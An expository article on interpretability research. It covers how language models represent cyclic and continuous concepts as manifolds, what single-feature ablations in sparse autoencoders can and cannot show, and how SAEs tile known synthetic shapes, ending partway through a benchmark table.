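# Testing whether a group of features forms a manifold

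## Features, circles and what it means for a group to be a manifold

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, what the network represents and how it computes. Researchers usually split a language model's internal state into many separate "features", each standing for one concept, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some concepts fit this scheme badly. The days of the week form a cycle, and in several language models the internal states for the seven days lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, although no single feature represents the whole circle. A curved shape with the values of one concept laid out along it is called a representation manifold. Calling a group of features a manifold means that the features jointly represent such a shape. This combines several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence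 for another.

### Activations as sums of directions

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer and token position, it holds a list of numbers called the activation vector, which has 4,096 entries in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Most studies take this vector from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes h for such a vector, but papers on features often write x, and the formulas below use x too.

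A single entry of the list rarely means much, so researchers look at directions in the 4,096-dimensional space instead. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave this idea its usual form, in which each feature has a fixed direction and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Part of the motivation came from word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems assigned to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The weak version is hard to refute, but a single counterexample refutes the strong one, and the survey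 lists the circular representation of weekdays among the counterexamples.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, superposition, is that the directions are only nearly perpendicular. Reading one feature then picks up a little interference from others, which is tolerable because few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand, with three directions in a plane at 120° to one another. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct values exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero,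 the same as if none were active.

Nobody hands researchers the list of directions, so they have to estimate it. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, fᵢ is that feature's strength on the current input, and b is a constant offset. The SAE sets negative strengths to zero, and training penalises total strength as well as reconstruction error, so most strengths are exactly zero on any one token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

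Because feature strengths in an SAE can't be negative, two directions can reach only the wedge between them. An SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point on a circle centred on zero, and it may well use many more. A circular concept therefore tends to appear in the dictionary as a group of features.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the weekday circle by clustering SAE features in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An idealised version of it serves as the running example. Number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, give each the angle θ = 2πk/7, and write the activation at a weekday token as

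x = μ + r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v) + e

The vector μ is the mean over all weekday inputs. The vectors u and v are perpendicular, each of length one, and mark out the plane of the circle; r is its radius. Everything else goes into e: the rest of the sentence, the grammar, the language, whatever else the model keeps at that position. With r = 1 the days sit here:

| Day | k | θ | Along u | Along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
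| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, are 0.87 apart. Days three steps apart, such as Monday and Thursday, are 1.95 apart. No arrangement on a single line can produce these distances, because putting the days in calendar order would place Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

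Real activations are less regular than a perfect heptagon, in which neighbouring days would all be 51.4° apart. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B. The circle is also not always the most prominent structure in the data. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and found the weekday plane in the second and third components. The first component mostly tracked the clock time mentioned in the prompt. Engels and colleagues also found their circles mostly in the second and third components. Their first component tracked intensity, which changes the radius, so they suggest thinking of the whole object as a cone.

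### One coordinate, several dimensions

The circle's intrinsic dimension is one, because you need only one number, the angle, to locate an activation on it. Intensity doesn't count towards this dimension because it measures how strongly the concept is present, not which value it has. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the shape, which is two for a flat circle and higher for a curve that twists out of a plane.

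A manifold can have far fewer dimensions than the space it occupies, as character counting shows. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break, which it must do to predict the next break in text of fixed width. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace one continuous curve. A curve is one-dimensional, but this one twists through several dimensions, six of which capture 95% of the variance among the averages. The researchers explain the twisting as a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would use too many dimensions, and placing the counts along a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

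Curved shapes turn up in models that researchers study with linear tools. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), attributed the apparent conflict to the word "linear", which had come to cover two ideas. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features add together and that scaling a feature up makes it more intense. Olah considers the second idea more fundamental, and it can hold for a circle. The weekday part of an activation adds to the other parts, and scaling it up increases the intensity without changing the angle, so the day stays the same. Each day then has its own ray from zero, and that ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

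The numbers in the table confirm this. Projecting every day onto Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less than zero for the other four, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday. A straight cut can also separate the weekend from the weekdays, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But it can't separate Tuesday and Thursday from the other days, because a straight cut through a circle can only separate one unbroken arc from the rest, and Wednesday lies between them. If the loop also extends into two further dimensions, as cos 2θ and sin 2θ, a flat cut can separate Tuesday and Thursday from the other five.

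Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue in general terms that the more dimensions a curve bends through, the richer the set of functions that one linear step can read from it, and linear steps make up much of what a layer does. They offer this as a working hypothesis about why the curves in models bend, but they show that the weekday and month loops in Mistral 7B, which look flat in a two-dimensional plot, also bend through a third component.

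### The general formula

The weekday formula singles out one concept and sweeps the rest into e. But the rest may contain curved shapes too. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the whole activation as

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

where each term is a point on a different manifold and only a few of the many possible manifolds contribute to any one input. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace of its own, and a smooth function turns intrinsic coordinates into a position there; for the weekdays, that function takes θ to r(cos θ, sin θ). Shrink a manifold to a ray and its term becomes a strength times a fixed direction. If every manifold is a ray, what remains is the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition carries over as well: it sets in when the dimensions of all the subspaces add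 up to more than the activation space has.

Engels and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar sum with a stricter condition on its parts. A feature counts as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into pieces that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into pieces that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. Neither formula is an established fact about language models. Bhalla and colleagues say they adopted theirs as a case in which they can reason exactly, and they admit that they use the word "manifold" partly in hope. Strictly, a manifold is smooth everywhere, but researchers observe only a cloud of points that seems to follow a curve.

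### Reading and changing an activation

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to predict some quantity from activation vectors. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the language model uses it. It can also mislead about the shape of the representation. Gurnee and colleagues' linear probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect prediction, even though the counts lie on a twisting curve. Similarly, height alone gives the step number on a spiral staircase, even though the staircase curves.

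The other tools change the activation and then run the rest of the model on the result. Ablation removes a target by overwriting it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes zero ablation, which replaces the target with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. The paper slightly favours mean ablation because zero has no special meaning for an activation. In the running example, mean ablation of the plane moves every day to the centre of the circle if the dataset contains all seven days equally often. Zero ablation also deletes any part of μ that lies in the plane.

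Patching replaces part of an activation with the value it has, or would have, on another input. To turn Monday into Thursday, a researcher replaces the coordinates (1.00, 0.00) with (−0.90, 0.43) and leaves μ and e unchanged. If the model then answers as though the prompt had said Thursday, the plane carries information that the model uses.

Steering pushes an activation towards a target, often gradually, and the route matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two routes. Linear steering goes straight from start to target. Manifold steering changes the intrinsic coordinate steadily and stays on the fitted curve. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the straight route is only 0.22 from the centre, where no weekday lies. Such a point is called off-manifold. The curved route's halfway point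 is still at radius 1, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

### Five claims in one sentence

"This group of features is a manifold" can mean any or all of the following:

1. These features belong together.
2. Their joint activity has a particular shape, such as a circle.
3. A position on that shape can be read from new data, which played no part in the fitting.
4. The model's output depends on that position.
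5. Positions between the known values are meaningful.

Each needs its own test. Shi and colleagues similarly separate claims about single features into six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can recover at least a little about the feature from the activations. The highest is that an account built on the feature correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. They warn against assuming that each level implies the next, and the same warning applies here.

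Deciding whether features belong together starts with when they are active. Co-activation is ambiguous evidence, though, because two unrelated concepts may appear in the same texts. An SAE also sometimes has no tidy group of features for a real curve. It may divide the curve into overlapping stretches (tiling), span it with a small fixed set of features (capture) or spread it over many partly redundant features (dilution), and these three cases produce different statistical patterns.

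Determining a group's shape requires examining its geometry, in more than two dimensions if possible. Seven values are weak evidence of shape, because some smooth closed curve passes through any seven distinct points. The 150 character counts constrain the curve far more tightly.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, some linear map will almost always send seven mean vectors to the corners of a heptagon in any order, even alphabetical order. A coordinate's good fit to the data used to find it is therefore weak evidence. The coordinate also has to predict something about inputs left out of the fit, and preferably about values of the concept that were left out.

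A well-fitted circle also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Engels and colleagues found clear weekday circles in GPT-2, but the model correctly answered only 8 of their 49 problems of the form "Two days from Monday is", and guessing among the seven days would get about 7. Only an intervention can show that the output depends on the coordinate. Even a successful intervention doesn't show how the model calculates the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, argues that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition.

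The meaning of the positions in between is the easiest of the five to take for granted, because drawing a curve fills the gaps automatically. Gupta and colleagues call the assumption that these positions are meaningful the continuous manifold assumption. They say it requires that ordinary inputs sometimes produce intermediate activations, and that those activations affect behaviour as an intermediate value of the concept should. Olah's example of supporting evidence was "midnight on Tuesday" landing between Tuesday and Wednesday. The assumption matters a great deal for the weekday circle, because the data fix only seven points and the arc of about 51° between each pair of neighbours comes from the fitted curve.

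## What removing one feature at a time can and cannot show

Removing a feature is the simplest causal experiment a sparse autoencoder allows. The researcher encodes an activation, sets one feature's strength to zero, decodes the result, runs the rest of the model on it and records how the output changes. Doing this to each member of a group in turn can't settle whether the group forms a circle, and an example small enough to compute by hand shows why.

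### Eight features on one circle

Suppose a concept lies on a circle of radius 1 around zero, and an SAE has eight features for it, with decoder directions at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. The SAE rebuilds every point from the two features on either side of it. A point δ degrees past one feature needs these strengths:

strength of the feature behind = sin(45° − δ) / sin 45°

strength of the feature ahead = sin δ / sin 45°

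On a feature's own angle the strengths are 1 and 0. Midway between two features, both are 0.541. Removing one of them there leaves a vector of length 0.541 that points along the survivor, 22.5° from the correct angle. Other positions give other results:

| Distance from the removed feature | Strength removed | Length left | Turn towards the survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | no direction left |
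| 15° | 0.71 | 0.37 | 30° |
| 22.5° | 0.54 | 0.54 | 22.5° |
| 30° | 0.37 | 0.71 | 15° |
| 45° or more | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0° |

Each feature is active only within 45° of its own angle, which is a quarter of the circle, so removing it changes nothing over the other three quarters. A researcher could therefore call the same feature essential, partly redundant or irrelevant, depending on which inputs are in the test set.

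A rival hypothesis is that the eight features detect eight unrelated concepts and their directions are all perpendicular. If each of eight test inputs activates a different feature, removing the third feature wipes out the signal for the third input and doesn't affect the other seven. The circle gives exactly the same result if the test inputs sit at the features' own angles. In a table of each removal's effect on each input, both hypotheses predict a 1 in every diagonal cell and a 0 everywhere else. Reordering the features around the circle also leaves the table unchanged.

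Using inputs at in-between angles still doesn't let the test distinguish a circle from unrelated detectors. A removal moves the activation by exactly the feature's strength, so two unrelated detectors that sometimes fire together can produce the same numbers as two neighbours on a circle. The overlap does suggest an order, but the researcher could see that from the feature strengths before removing anything. Recording the score of every possible answer would add a little. On the circle, removing the 0° feature at its own angle also lowers the reading along the 45° direction by 0.71, but that figure is the cosine between the two decoder directions, which the researcher can get from the dictionary without any experiment. Removing the whole plane that two neighbouring features span does distinguish the hypotheses, because it erases all eight values on the circle but only two with unrelated detectors.

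The results also depend on where the SAE places its features. A second SAE trained from a different random start might have its eight directions 22.5° further round. A value that lay midway between two of the first SAE's features would then line up with a single feature, and removing that feature would leave none of the signal instead of 0.541 of it, even though the model hasn't changed. Bhalla and colleagues regard these alternative tilings as equally valid descriptions of one shape, and suggest that they may explain why SAE features differ between training runs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a way to check for this in an image model. It compares the effect of removing a feature with that of removing its closest match in a second SAE, and also with replacements built from several features, because the second SAE may have split the first one's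 feature into parts.

### Two signed axes

Some analyses instead describe the plane by two perpendicular axes, as PCA does. Coordinates along an axis can be negative, so each axis contributes to almost every point on the circle. Removing one axis at a time then fails in a different way.

In the weekday example, day k has coordinates cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), with k = 0 for Monday. Setting the sine coordinate to zero leaves only the cosine, which is the same for day k and day 7 − k. Tuesday and Sunday both end up at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. Only Monday still has a unique position. Someone guessing the day from the cosine alone would be right every time for Monday and half the time for the other days, or 4 times in 7 on average.

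It would be tempting to conclude that the sine axis encodes the difference between Tuesday and Sunday. But nothing about the circle singles out that axis. Turn both axes by one day, so that the surviving coordinate runs along Tuesday's direction, and the confusions change:

| Coordinate that survives | Days that become identical |
|---|---|
| Along Monday's direction (the cosine) | Tuesday and Sunday, Wednesday and Saturday, Thursday and Friday |
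| Along Tuesday's direction | Monday and Wednesday, Thursday and Sunday, Friday and Saturday |
| At 90° to Monday's direction (the sine) | none |

The last row may be the most misleading. Zeroing the cosine leaves seven different sine values, so a sufficiently flexible probe could still recover every day, and the cosine axis would look dispensable. Zeroing the sine looks destructive. But the two axes have the same role in the geometry, and the results differ only because of where the axes fall relative to the seven points. Removing the whole plane maps every day to the same point, whichever axes the researcher used to describe the plane.

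### What to put in the feature's place

The value that overwrites a removed feature has effects of its own. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) splits the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the harm done by the information the new value introduces into the rest of the model. The new value may make the input look like a different input, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the activation in a way that never occurred in training.

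To estimate the size of the spoofing effect, they searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the particular input, so they attribute damage beyond this minimum to spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on a task in which it completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The components were attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, the other main part of each layer. For the median component, the best constant did only 33% as much damage as the mean and 11% as much as zero. This suggests that most of the damage measured by either standard method comes from spoofing, and that the problem is worse with zero. They tested whole components, however, not SAE features.

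Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure interventions on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value for a statement, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. In an invented example, a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so the midpoint is an activation of 2. Setting the neuron to an activation of zero on the true statement puts it at −2, well past its value for the false one. Doing the same on the false statement puts it at +2, which exaggerates the existing signal. Setting the neuron to its mean over a balanced dataset puts it near the midpoint, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that this holds only on average, because pairs of statements with a small contrast get a large dose.

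Zero is easier to justify for an SAE feature, because it is the feature's ordinary off state and its value on most tokens. The mean can even be the less natural choice. In the eight-feature example, with inputs spread evenly round the circle, each feature's average strength is 0.13. Fixing a feature at that value leaves it weakly active at its own angle and also turns it on slightly over the three quarters of the circle where it should be off. The point opposite the feature, which zero ablation would leave unchanged, moves inwards from radius 1 to 0.87. For a signed axis, the mean is the better choice. If the centre of the circle lies five radii from zero along the sine axis, zeroing that coordinate moves every day about five radii from where any weekday belongs.

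Neither choice keeps the activation on the circle. If the activation lies at a feature's own angle, removing that feature moves it to the centre, where no weekday lies. If it lies midway between two features, removing one leaves a short vector at a valid angle. If radius measures intensity, as on the cone that Engels and colleagues describe, the model then receives a faint version of the neighbouring value, so the experiment has partly replaced the concept's value as well as weakening it. Bhalla and colleagues similarly expect steering through one feature to be brittle, because it tends to push an activation off a curved shape rather than along it.

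### Why single effects don't add up to the group's effect

Adding the effects of removing eight features one at a time always gives the effect of removing all eight on the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction is itself a sum. This may not hold for the output of a non-linear computation that takes the reconstruction as input.

At the point midway between two of the eight features, each feature supplies half the signal along the point's own direction (0.541 × cos 22.5° = 0.5). If the threshold for a correct answer is 0.4, removing either feature leaves a signal of 0.5, so each looks unnecessary, even though removing both makes the answer wrong. With the same geometry but a threshold of 0.6, removing either feature makes the answer wrong, so the single effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

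Redundancy makes the first pattern worse. If five near-identical features each carry a fifth of the signal, removing any one leaves 80% of it. Such duplicates can be hard to spot because they may not fire together. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how an SAE can split one direction, such as colour, into several features that each respond to colour only in certain contexts. Removing one of them then removes colour from only some sentences.

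Overlap produces the second pattern when the researcher projects out a feature's whole direction rather than subtracting only the contribution that the SAE assigns to it. At the midpoint, projecting out either neighbour's direction removes 85% of the activation's squared length. Adding the two effects would give 171%, which is impossible because no more than 100% can be removed.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general accounting. For two components A and B,

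effect of removing A and B = effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B

and for a larger set there is one interaction term for every subset of two or more. With eight features that makes 247 interaction terms, and single removals measure none of them. The terms can be large. The researchers worked with GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task and replaced the outputs of attention heads with their outputs on a different prompt. Replacing all 144 heads cut the model's preference for the right name by 3.68 logits (a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token). That was less than the cut from replacing only the 26 heads known to perform the task.

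Features don't always interact, though. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the information that bypasses it vanishes when the later layers respond linearly over the range in question, and stays small when the intervention moves the activation only a little. In some experiments, the effects of features add almost perfectly. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of SAE on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and picked the feature that correlated best with each concept value. They then steered these features singly and in pairs, and measured how each concept changed using a probe on the model's last layer. The sum of the two single effects predicted the effect of steering both features,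 with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

They call features with this property disjoint, and they stress that it doesn't make the features independent. To measure selectivity, they divided a feature's effect on its own concept by its combined effect on the others. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model, so the side effects typically outweighed the intended effect. Yet the features had looked cleanly separated when judged by correlation, because most responded to only one concept. Each concept was still spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance.

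The result rules out a blanket claim that feature effects never add. But the additive pairs came from different concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, while the eight-feature manifold problem concerns neighbouring features within one concept. All four concepts were also categorical, and Mueller and colleagues name continuous concepts as a gap for later work. They also took their measurements from a probe, not from the model's own answers.

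### Later layers compensate

A small effect is also hard to interpret because later parts of the network may make up for the removed feature. Researchers first noticed this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small, where certain "backup" heads took over a name-completion task when the heads that normally did it were removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that whole layers can compensate too, with one attention layer making up for the removal of another. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches units off at random during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

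Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text, one attention head at a time. The measure compares what a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with what the model loses when the head goes. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal costs only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation, the step that rescales an activation to a standard size. Removing a component usually shrinks the activation, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. In the eight-feature example, rescaling the plane by itself would stretch the leftover 0.541 back to 1 and hide the lost length, though not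 the 22.5° error. (In a real model the plane is only a small part of the activation, so the stretch would be much weaker.)

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single clear explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They then changed the value of these core neurons in steps and measured the contributions of 81 directions in later layers. If a backup switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 contributions changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the core neurons. On this account, the later components oppose the signal all the time, and removing the signal also removes their opposition.

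*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) is consistent with this picture, since it reports that layers correct one another on nearly all tokens even without ablation. But the brake may not explain all of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL after the loss of ten heads that retrieve information. Of 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer and now did so less, and 0.51 came from other components that contributed more. Some of those other components could be brakes that the analysis hadn't identified, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues is also narrow. It comes mainly from one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and in GPT-2 small their straight-line rule held for seven of the ten heads they could test.

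Under either account, if removing only the Tuesday feature barely changes the answer, the model may not use that feature, or later layers may compensate for its removal.

### Removing features singly in practice

The largest figure comes from a toy model that Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained to compress 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The model kept 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features each and matched each surviving true feature to the SAE feature with the nearest decoder direction. To test each match, Bal presented the true feature alone and zeroed the matched SAE feature. This had no effect for 17 of the 22 features (77%) in a deliberately degraded SAE, and for 2 of the 22 in a good one.

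The abstract describes the 77% as features that had passed a standard test of recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90 with the true direction, but the body of the paper identifies only one of the 17 as passing. A later run gives better figures because it counted only features that passed. It found 3 of 18 inert in the degraded SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. A first trial on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with a looser cosine threshold, found 1 of 7 inert.

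Here, "inert" means only that the SAE feature never became active when its true feature was present, so there was nothing to remove. The good SAE's two cases arose because the toy model had stored pairs of true features in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE had learned one feature for the whole axis. An SAE feature can't be negative, so it was active for only one member of the pair. Steering along the same axis with the sign reversed still worked. In the two cases, it moved the intended feature 203 and 310 times as much as the average of the others. A researcher relying on removal would have dismissed a direction that the model could use. Bal acknowledges limits that include synthetic data, one random seed for these results, and true features tested only in isolation.

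Reports of null results in real networks are easy to find. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that in a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers already knew it was tied to. The paper attributes this to redundancy among features and to the model's ability to recover the same information from other tokens. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a classifier of aircraft images, suppressing any one of eight selected features across the entire image never changed the predicted class.

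When removing a feature has an effect, that effect may differ between contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single features from the layer-12 residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in all the output logits. Removing a feature always changes the layer-12 activation along the feature's decoder direction, and they tested whether the output also changes in a constant direction.

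Individual features rarely pushed the output in one consistent direction. Of the 10,632 features that were involved in recalling which country a city belongs to and had enough data to analyse, only 25 did. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, showed some low-dimensional pattern, usually one that spanned several directions. Of 239 selected features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only 3 had a consistent direction. That makes sense, because a feature that helps with copying must favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

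So an effect measured on a few prompts may not carry over to others, even for a feature with a clear meaning. A low-dimensional pattern in these output changes is also not evidence of a representation manifold, because the pattern describes what later layers do with one feature in different contexts, while a manifold is a shape that many activations form at one layer. The study covers only one layer of one model, and more than half of the features with enough data fitted none of its geometric categories.

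### What a single removal does establish

A positive result is stronger evidence than a null one. If zeroing a feature on a given input reliably damages the answer, the feature is locally necessary, meaning that the answer depends on its contribution, at least on that input and with the rest of the network in its usual state. If the same removal leaves other inputs and outputs unaffected, the effect is also selective. In Bal's good SAE, the median removal moved the intended feature 134 times as much as the average of the others, so the method can be very precise under favourable conditions.

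Removing one feature at a time works best when the feature has one narrow function. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features that respond to a single vocabulary item, drawn from 3.9 million features across six models, and found that zeroing them lowered the logits by a statistically significant amount. A feature that covers a short stretch of a manifold may behave similarly. If removing it makes the model worse at handling Tuesday but hardly affects Friday, the researcher has learned something about which values the feature serves.

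Two precautions make such results more trustworthy. The first is to check that the feature is active on the test inputs, which takes almost no effort and would have caught every inert case that Bal found. The second is to compare the damage with what happens when other features that are active about as often and as strongly are removed. Hoang and colleagues did this for small sets of features, using a task where the model had to output the label that the prompt attached to certain words. When they removed nine features together, accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine comparable features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average. They add that this doesn't mean each of the nine is necessary on its own.

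## How sparse autoencoders encode shapes that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true shape of a concept inside a real language model, so it is hard to check whether a test that finds a circle is right. Synthetic data makes this possible because researchers choose the shapes themselves. They add up points from the shapes to make artificial activation vectors, train an SAE on those vectors and compare its features with the shapes. The features can relate to a known circle in quite different ways, depending mostly on how many can be active at once and on what the training penalises.

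### Capture

For anyone who wants to interpret the features, the best outcome is that a few of them span the shape's subspace and that the same few do the work everywhere on it. Bhalla and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let k be the shape's embedding dimension. An SAE captures the shape at precision ε if there is one fixed set S of at most k features such that, for every point x on the shape,

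‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where the sum runs only over the features in S. The definition covers the strengths as well as the directions. On the circle with eight features from the ablation example, the features at 0° and 90° span the whole plane. But each is active on only a quarter of the circle, so the pair rebuilds nothing on the other half, and the SAE hasn't captured the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that certain conditions guarantee capture. Suppose that k features span exactly the shape's subspace and that the SAE reconstructs every point on the shape with an error of at most λ. Suppose also that the dictionary's mutual coherence, μ, is below 1/(2k − 1), where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions. Then an idealised encoder using the same dictionary captures the shape with an error at most proportional to λ.

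The theorem has to deal with the fact that a large dictionary offers many ways to build the same vector. Low coherence makes the features outside the right group poor substitutes for those inside it. In the proof, the total strength that leaks to outside features is at most

Cλ / (1 − (2k − 1)μ)

where C depends only on μ and k. Ignoring the outside features therefore adds little error. As μ approaches its limit, the denominator approaches zero and the bound becomes useless.

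These conditions are hard to meet. The limit on μ is 0.33 for a circle, 0.20 for a shape in three dimensions and 0.14 for one in four, and it applies to the whole dictionary. A set of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions will typically include a pair with a cosine of about 0.4, which is too high even for a circle. A single pair of near-duplicates anywhere in the dictionary also voids the guarantee, even for unrelated shapes.

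The idealised encoder is a method called orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the direction that best matches the activation, works out what is left over, picks the next direction, and so on, and it allows negative strengths. A normal SAE encoder makes a single pass and allows only positive ones, which is why an SAE needs at least three directions to go round a circle centred on zero. Three lines through one point in a plane can't all be more than 60° apart, so at least one pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5 or more, above the limit of 0.33. An SAE whose features for the circle all lie in its plane therefore can't both rebuild the circle and meet the theorem's conditions. (A circle that sits away from zero along a third dimension avoids the problem, because three perpendicular directions can surround it.)

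*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no single-pass encoder of this kind can recover every sparse code when the dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, although it may still do well on typical data. A better encoder may not be enough. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), an iterative solver that used an SAE's frozen dictionary still did worse than a method that learned its own dictionary. The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains k suitable directions, which may be the harder condition to meet.

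### Tiling, shattering and dilution

If more than k features encode one shape, the same ones need not be active everywhere on it, and each can specialise in one region. Bhalla and colleagues compare this arrangement, called tiling, to place cells in the hippocampus, which are neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

Shattering is the sharpest form of tiling, in which different regions of the shape have almost entirely separate sets of active features. Activity passes from one feature to the next along the shape, and a larger shape needs more features. In dilution, several features are active at each point and neighboring points share most of them, but no group of k features accounts for the whole shape. The full group needed to cover it is often about ten times larger than the embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues describe dilution as tiling by groups of features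 instead of individual ones.

All three arrangements can rebuild activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one an SAE has learned. To tell them apart, Bhalla and colleagues count the features that are active on at least 10% of a shape's points. They also measure how widely each feature's active points are spread, on a scale where 0 means they form a tight cluster and 1 means they cover the whole shape. Each feature in the eight-feature circle scores 0.40.

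### The benchmark

Bhalla and colleagues built their synthetic data from eight types of shape:

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 |
| Swiss roll (a sheet rolled into a spiral) | 2 | 3 |
| Torus (the surface of a doughnut) | 2 | 4 |

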